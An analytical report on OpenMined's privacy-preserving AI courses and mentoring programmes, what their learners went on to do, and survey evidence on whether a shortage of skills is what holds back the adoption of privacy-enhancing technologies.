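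Introduction to Remote Data Science looks like a replacement for the enterprise course, though OpenMined does not seem to have said so. Remote data science means sending code to where data is held and receiving only approved results. In OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 2*, data owners and data scientists do this over PyGrid, a network on which they can train models together. Facebook AI similarly described the enterprise course in 2020 as teaching students to search for, clean and analyse data they could not see, across several organisations, by remote execution. The mobile course has no obvious successor.

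According to the reported figures, the two courses that OpenMined certainly released account for about 67 of the 146 planned hours. Introduction to Remote Data Science would add an unknown number of hours to that total.

It is unclear whether the United Nations group ever issued its certification in private data analysis. In 2020, OpenMined called the certification "forthcoming" and promised only that it would "seek to" design suitable content. OpenMined's *RFI Response* (2022), a letter to the White House, describes its work with the UN but does not mention a certification. This is only weak evidence that none was issued, since the letter was about government policy.

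OpenMined also told the White House that it educated "thousands of professionals" about PETs. It did not break that number down by course or separate those who signed up from those who finished. The course repository has 73 forks, or personal copies, but students could download the notebooks without making one. Neither number shows what share of students finished, which matters because the course is free and requires 60 hours of work.

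### Can society have both privacy and transparency?

The central claim of *Our Privacy Opportunity* is that new technology allows more privacy and more transparency. Transparency means that people can get the information they need to make a decision. OpenMined's *Society Runs on Information Flows* illustrates the claim with a curve showing the best available combinations of the two. Moving along the curve increases one and reduces the other, but privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) push the whole curve outwards, so people can learn more with the same amount of privacy.

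Maya's age check supports this modest version of the claim, because the bar learns what it needs and she reveals less. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a larger case, in which outside researchers can examine AI systems through OpenMined's software without exposing sensitive information.

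OpenMined also makes the bolder claim that governments "won't have to choose" between citizens' privacy and national security, or companies between privacy and accuracy. This does not follow from the chart, because someone still has to pick a point on the curve after it moves. Trask and colleagues wrote more cautiously that PETs "may substantially reduce" the trade-offs.

OpenMined also taught students about the remaining drawbacks of these methods. Faster machines will help with the computation and network traffic that the encrypted methods need, but they cannot remove the noise that differential privacy adds.

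OpenMined argues that privacy can improve accuracy, despite the noise it adds, by attracting more data. Its article on the benefits of privacy uses an economic model in which people drop out of a study as protection weakens. Accuracy is highest somewhere in the middle, because very strong protection adds enough noise to ruin the result and very weak protection leaves too few participants.

The model depends on people noticing how well a study protects them and acting on it. OpenMined concedes that companies often collect data in ways people cannot see, and wrote elsewhere that most people value a service more than they worry about privacy. Such people would not drop out, so a company would gain little accuracy by protecting them. The argument is more convincing for hospitals, which withhold data when they distrust the arrangements.

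A deeper objection is that a data flow can be technically private and still be wrong. Suppose a health insurer asks a hospital whether an applicant has ever had treatment for depression. The insurer never sees her file, the hospital signs the answer, and a proof confirms that the calculation was correct. Only that answer leaves the hospital, but the insurer rejects her because of it. Trask and colleagues recognised this danger, giving the example of a company that trains an algorithm on encrypted records of people's online activity, adds differential privacy, and uses what it learns to manipulate them. The Open University's *Structured Transparency*, a lesson on the same framework, cautions that PETs "aren't a silver bullet" and advises learners to check whether the flow itself is ethical.

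One reply is Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy. A patient expects her doctor to know about her depression, but a later part of OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* explains that passing medical data to an insurer goes against what patients expect. The insurer's question would therefore violate her privacy no matter how well the hospital encrypted her file.

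This deals with the insurer but changes what the course's main claim means. On OpenMined's chart, privacy is roughly how much people keep hidden, and technology can increase it. In contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow is appropriate, and encryption can't make an inappropriate flow appropriate. Trask and colleagues acknowledged that different communities would disagree widely about which flows are appropriate, and limited most of their paper to how to enforce a flow once somebody has chosen it.

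Flow governance is the part of the framework that could give the applicant a say in that choice. Trask and colleagues define it as a guarantee for every party with standing over how information should be used, but do not specify who has standing. If only the hospital and the insurer hold pieces of the key, they can approve the question without her. If a patients' group also holds a piece and every holder must agree, that group can veto the question, but it could also block a study that would help other patients.

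## What learners did afterwards and what the evidence shows

### From places offered to work done

The evidence about the two programmes gets thinner the closer it comes to practice.

| | Secure and Private AI (2019) | Private AI Series (from 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Places offered | 5,000 supported places and 300 Nanodegrees, plus free access for anyone | Free access, with no published number of places |
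| People enrolled | No published figure | No separate figure, only OpenMined's "thousands of professionals" |
| People who finished | No total, only individual accounts | No published figure |
| People who contributed to tools or research | At least four named people | At least one named person |
| People who used the techniques at work | At least two, both on OpenMined's own projects | No clear example |

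Most of the named people come from interviews that OpenMined published with its own contributors. Those interviews would not include a learner who went on to protect data at a bank or one who gave up in the second week. The numbers in the last two rows are therefore minimums and cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

Udacity seems to have awarded the 300 Nanodegrees. One scholar, whose project notes appear on Ecosyste.ms, reported being chosen for the second phase "along with 299 other Participants". OpenMined later described these awards as creating "a pipeline of privacy-focused AI talent". But neither Nanodegree was about privacy, so the awards are weak evidence of what scholars later did with privacy-preserving AI.

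### Five learners

Ivoline Ngong gives the Udacity course the most credit. She told OpenMined (2024) that it first introduced her to differential privacy, federated learning and secure multi-party computation, and played "a pivotal role" in shaping her career and motivating her to do a PhD. Her first technical work for OpenMined was on PySyft, where she helped write versions of common numerical operations that automatically add the right noise. By March 2024 she was a PhD student at the University of Vermont and a member of OpenMined's research staff.

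Nabanita Dash took longer to get involved. She was a second-year student looking for articles on federated learning when she came across the course. She finished it but, as she told OpenMined (2021), was "not ready to commit to the codebase". About a year later she tried again and added a small feature to PySyft with help from its maintainers. By October 2021 she was on OpenMined's differential privacy team and working as a software developer at Julia Computing.

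Tudor Cebere did only part of the course. A few months later, he and fellow students entered a contest on machine learning in healthcare and won the main prize after using PySyft to demonstrate federated learning. One of his teammates, George-Cristian Muraru, became a contributor and told Cebere about the community. Cebere was working full time on PySyft by March 2021, when OpenMined (2021) interviewed him, and he also mentored contributors in Google Summer of Code. The course probably gave him the idea for the contest, but his friend Muraru brought him into OpenMined.

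Madison Estabrook, who had held one of the Facebook scholarships, wrote an example notebook that replaced the toy dataset in a PySyft tutorial with a more realistic one. She presented it to new learners in 2020. She told OpenMined (2020) that she remembered some of her fellow teachers from the scholarship, so they had probably held one too.

The only named example from the Private AI Series is Curtis Mitchell, a software engineer who already knew OpenMined from its 2020 conference. When he started Our Privacy Opportunity, he sent in a fix for a broken button on the course website. He told OpenMined (2022) that one of its leaders then asked if he would like to do more. He spent a few months on the website and later worked on PySyft's differential privacy features. According to OpenMined's *Padawan Program Alumni*, he took a job at the US Census Bureau in June 2023. Mitchell does not credit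 the course with that job, and he had already worked at several start-ups and NASA.

### The bootcamp, the fellowships and the Padawan Program

Dash started writing code a year after finishing the course, which suggests that the course alone did not prepare people to work on PySyft. OpenMined tried several ways to help learners move from the course to that work.

The first was a volunteer Learning Team, which OpenMined set up to run bootcamps and study groups and to help learners contribute code. Its leader, Yemissi Kifouly, had taken part in Facebook's earlier PyTorch scholarship, according to Udacity. The team's first bootcamp began on 24 July 2020 and covered the first eight PySyft tutorials in four weeks. OpenMined required experience with Python, deep learning and PyTorch, offered no certificate, and made the final project optional. Almost 100 people applied for 15 places. OpenMined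 suggested the Udacity course to anyone who wanted to learn alone.

OpenMined promised many more bootcamps with higher participant limits, but it is unclear whether they took place. It also ran a mentoring scheme, which later stopped taking applicants. The scheme's application form, *Receive OM Mentorship*, directed people to the Private AI Series instead.

The fellowships paid people to write software. OpenMined dates the announcement of PyTorch's $250,000 to 6 December 2019. Some fellows would connect PySyft to CrypTen, PyTorch's library for computing on secret-shared data, and others would make PySyft work on phones and in web browsers. PyTorch also planned cash prizes for anyone who could speed up a PySyft demonstration or break into one of OpenMined's servers.

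OpenMined named nine fellows and said it was "strongly biased" towards people who already contributed code. The money therefore mostly kept trained people working and did little to train new ones. None of the nine mentioned the Udacity course in their profiles. Muraru, one of the fellows, said a friend had told him about PySyft. That friend may have been Cebere, in which case the course deserves some indirect credit.

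The later Padawan Program offered one-to-one mentoring. Over six to nine weeks, each participant worked through notebooks on how PySyft was built and could try to contribute a change to it. OpenMined reported 44 graduates from four rounds: 19 in the second, seven in the third, and nine each in the fourth and fifth. Three people in the fifth round described submitting changes to PySyft, at least two of them for the first time.

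Vinal Bang, one of the graduates profiled, is the best example of someone using OpenMined's training at work. As an engineer at the privacy company Oblivious, he was connecting its technology to PySyft, and he said the programme had helped him a lot with the job. Another graduate, the Seoul urologist Jungyo Suh, was testing whether homomorphic encryption is practical in clinical settings, but he did not say that the programme had led him to this.

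Many graduates already had privacy skills when they arrived. In the third round, for example, Ajinkya Mulay was in the fifth year of a PhD on differential privacy and federated learning, and Khoa Nguyen was building a system that used homomorphic encryption. Some people took part in more than one of OpenMined's schemes, so adding up the participants in every scheme would overstate how many people OpenMined had trained. Zarreen Reza and Nilansh Rajput taught at the 2020 bootcamp before they became Padawans, and Ngong was already a research scientist at OpenMined when she graduated.

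Even with better training, learners were limited by unfinished software. A data scientist at Rootstrap who went through the Padawan Program was excited about PySyft, but wrote that there was "still too much to be done" before anyone could apply it to real cases. The version at that time, more than three years after the Udacity course opened, was a test release of PySyft 0.7.

### Reuse by other teachers

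At least two other courses have used the material. A collection of deep-learning course notebooks labelled NCTU, probably National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, includes a copy of Udacity's differential privacy notebook with a link to the original. The copy doesn't show how many students used the notebook.

The other is The Open University's *Introduction to Privacy Engineering* (2023), a free 30-hour course for software developers on the university's OpenLearn Create site. One lesson, *Contextual Integrity and the Privacy-Transparency Tradeoff*, assigns OpenMined's article *Society Runs on Information Flows* and a question about how it changes students' idea of personal data. The course does not name a university team as its author, so it is weaker evidence of academic approval than readers might assume from the university's name. It was still a test version when last updated in December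 2023, and it has one review.

### How the material aged

The parts of the Udacity course that rely least on PySyft have lasted best. Most of the exercises in the differential privacy notebook need only NumPy, a standard Python library for working with numbers, so the parallel databases, the coin-flip survey and the vote among ten hospitals should still run with few or no changes.

The exercise with 100 teachers is more likely to break, because it imports a tool from an early version of PySyft. Udacity's instructions specify PyTorch 1.0 but tell students to install PySyft without giving a version number. Anyone who follows them now will normally get a recent PySyft, which OpenMined has rebuilt since 2019, and the import will probably fail. The exercises in federated learning and encrypted computation probably have the same problem, since they use more of the old commands. A patient student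 could find the 2019 versions of all the software, but would then be learning commands that don't work in the current version.

Students once used PySyft to train models across simulated hospitals. OpenMined's *PySyft* now describes it as a tool for remote data science. A researcher writes code using a mock dataset with the same structure as the real one but random values. The data owner's staff then read the code and decide whether to run it on the real data. Differential privacy and the other techniques mainly serve to approve some requests automatically, so that staff do not have to read everything.

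With this change, a hospital's own staff would have to judge whether a stranger's code could leak a patient's record. The Udacity course gave little practice in that beyond the subtraction attack. The later course, Introduction to Remote Data Science, was closer to the new design, but it is also dated, because OpenMined has since marked its PyGrid network as deprecated, meaning people should stop using it.

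PySyft has changed since the Rootstrap review. OpenMined says outside researchers have used it to study recommendation systems at Dailymotion, and that Reddit uses it for its external research programme. It also lists projects with the national statistics offices of the United States, Canada and Italy. These examples don't show that people who took the courses did the work.

The Udacity course is still available. Udacity lists it as free, with seven lessons, and says it was last updated on 1 December 2025 but not what changed. The only prerequisite Udacity now lists is fluent English, which is misleading because the notebook assumes students can already train a neural network. It is unclear whether the Private AI Series is still open to new students.

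### Was a shortage of skills the main obstacle?

Research from 2024 to 2026 usually finds that a lack of skills is one of several problems organisations face. It cannot settle whether Trask was right that a lack of skills was the main barrier in 2019.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives Trask some support. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) lists workforce constraints, high costs and a lack of federal guidance, in no ranked order, as three things that may hold back PETs. Training courses can't remove some of the causes of high costs. For example, computing on data under homomorphic encryption can take up to a million times as long as computing on unencrypted data.

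In 2022, privacy officials at 20 of 24 federal agencies told GAO they had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. GAO noted in March 2026 that 13 of the 20 had attributed this to a lack of guidance or a lack of expertise. Gaps in skills are hard to separate from gaps in the law, because clear rules might reduce the number of experts an agency needs to interpret them, and more experts might help it cope with vague rules.

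Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held a workshop in February 2024 for more than 30 people, including staff from the NHS, banks and PET companies. In the ICO's *Tackling barriers to privacy-enhancing technologies adoption*, participants blamed cost and a lack of expertise for failures to win support inside their organisations. But they wanted broader expertise than Trask's, saying they needed teams with legal, financial and technical knowledge to make a business case. They also said that PETs brought no immediate revenue and that no regulator was pressing them to act.

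Those complaints fit the Private AI Series, with its introductory course for managers, better than the Udacity course. The participants also asked training providers to add PETs to their courses and keep the courses affordable. However, one participant said they might now hesitate more to recommend PET products because they understood how immature the market was.

Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar (2025) got similar answers in *Adopt a PET!*, when they surveyed 22 people working in industry in Canada. The respondents wanted technology that fitted their existing systems, satisfied regulators and was worth the money. They mentioned training mainly as a cost. Several also looked to their competitors and clients, and one pointed out that a small company has to explain to customers why it uses technology that big corporations have not fully adopted. A skilled data scientist would not remove that problem.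 The sample is too small to rank the barriers, and the researchers recruited most of it through one non-profit's mailing list.

A 2025 survey by a European marketing federation gave a much more encouraging figure, with 92% of organisations saying they used PETs. According to The Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026), they mainly meant anonymisation and pseudonymisation, which include replacing names with codes. Netflix did roughly the same before researchers identified its users, so the 92% is little evidence of how widely the techniques in OpenMined's courses are used. The organisations named low awareness, high costs, uncertain regulation and a shortage of specialist suppliers as the barriers.

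The most direct evidence of a skills gap concerns privacy staff in general. In *Exploring the State of Privacy in 2025*, a survey by ISACA, an association for technology auditors and managers, 61% of respondents named experience with different technologies as a gap and 48% named technical expertise. These figures support Trask's claim that skills are scarce, but not his claim that this scarcity is the main obstacle.

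A British and American project on childhood cancer resembles Trask's hospital example, and it needed surprisingly few PET specialists. Some of these cancers affect fewer than two children per million each year, so each country has too few cases to study alone. *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a pilot in which approved queries run separately on each country's cancer records. A secure enclave adds up the two countries' totals, so neither side sees the other's figures. The system then adds Laplace noise with an epsilon of 1 and hides any result below five.

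The analysts did not have to write code, and the queries resembled ones they already used. Duality, a PET company, supplied the platform, and experts from the US standards agency helped choose the epsilon and the cut-off. The biggest reported gain was faster approval. The English cancer registry completed in about two months a process that typically takes over a year. The researchers had not yet produced their real statistics, so the pilot showed that PETs could speed up approval but not that they improved the science.

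Someone on such a project still has to understand differential privacy. At an epsilon of 1, a count of five cases would typically be off by about one, which is a large error for a rare cancer. Ten tables that each include the same child could bring that child's total epsilon to 10. The Government Digital Service gave the epsilon for each result but no limit on the total. Setting that limit takes expertise, but a few specialists could do it for all of a registry's analysts.
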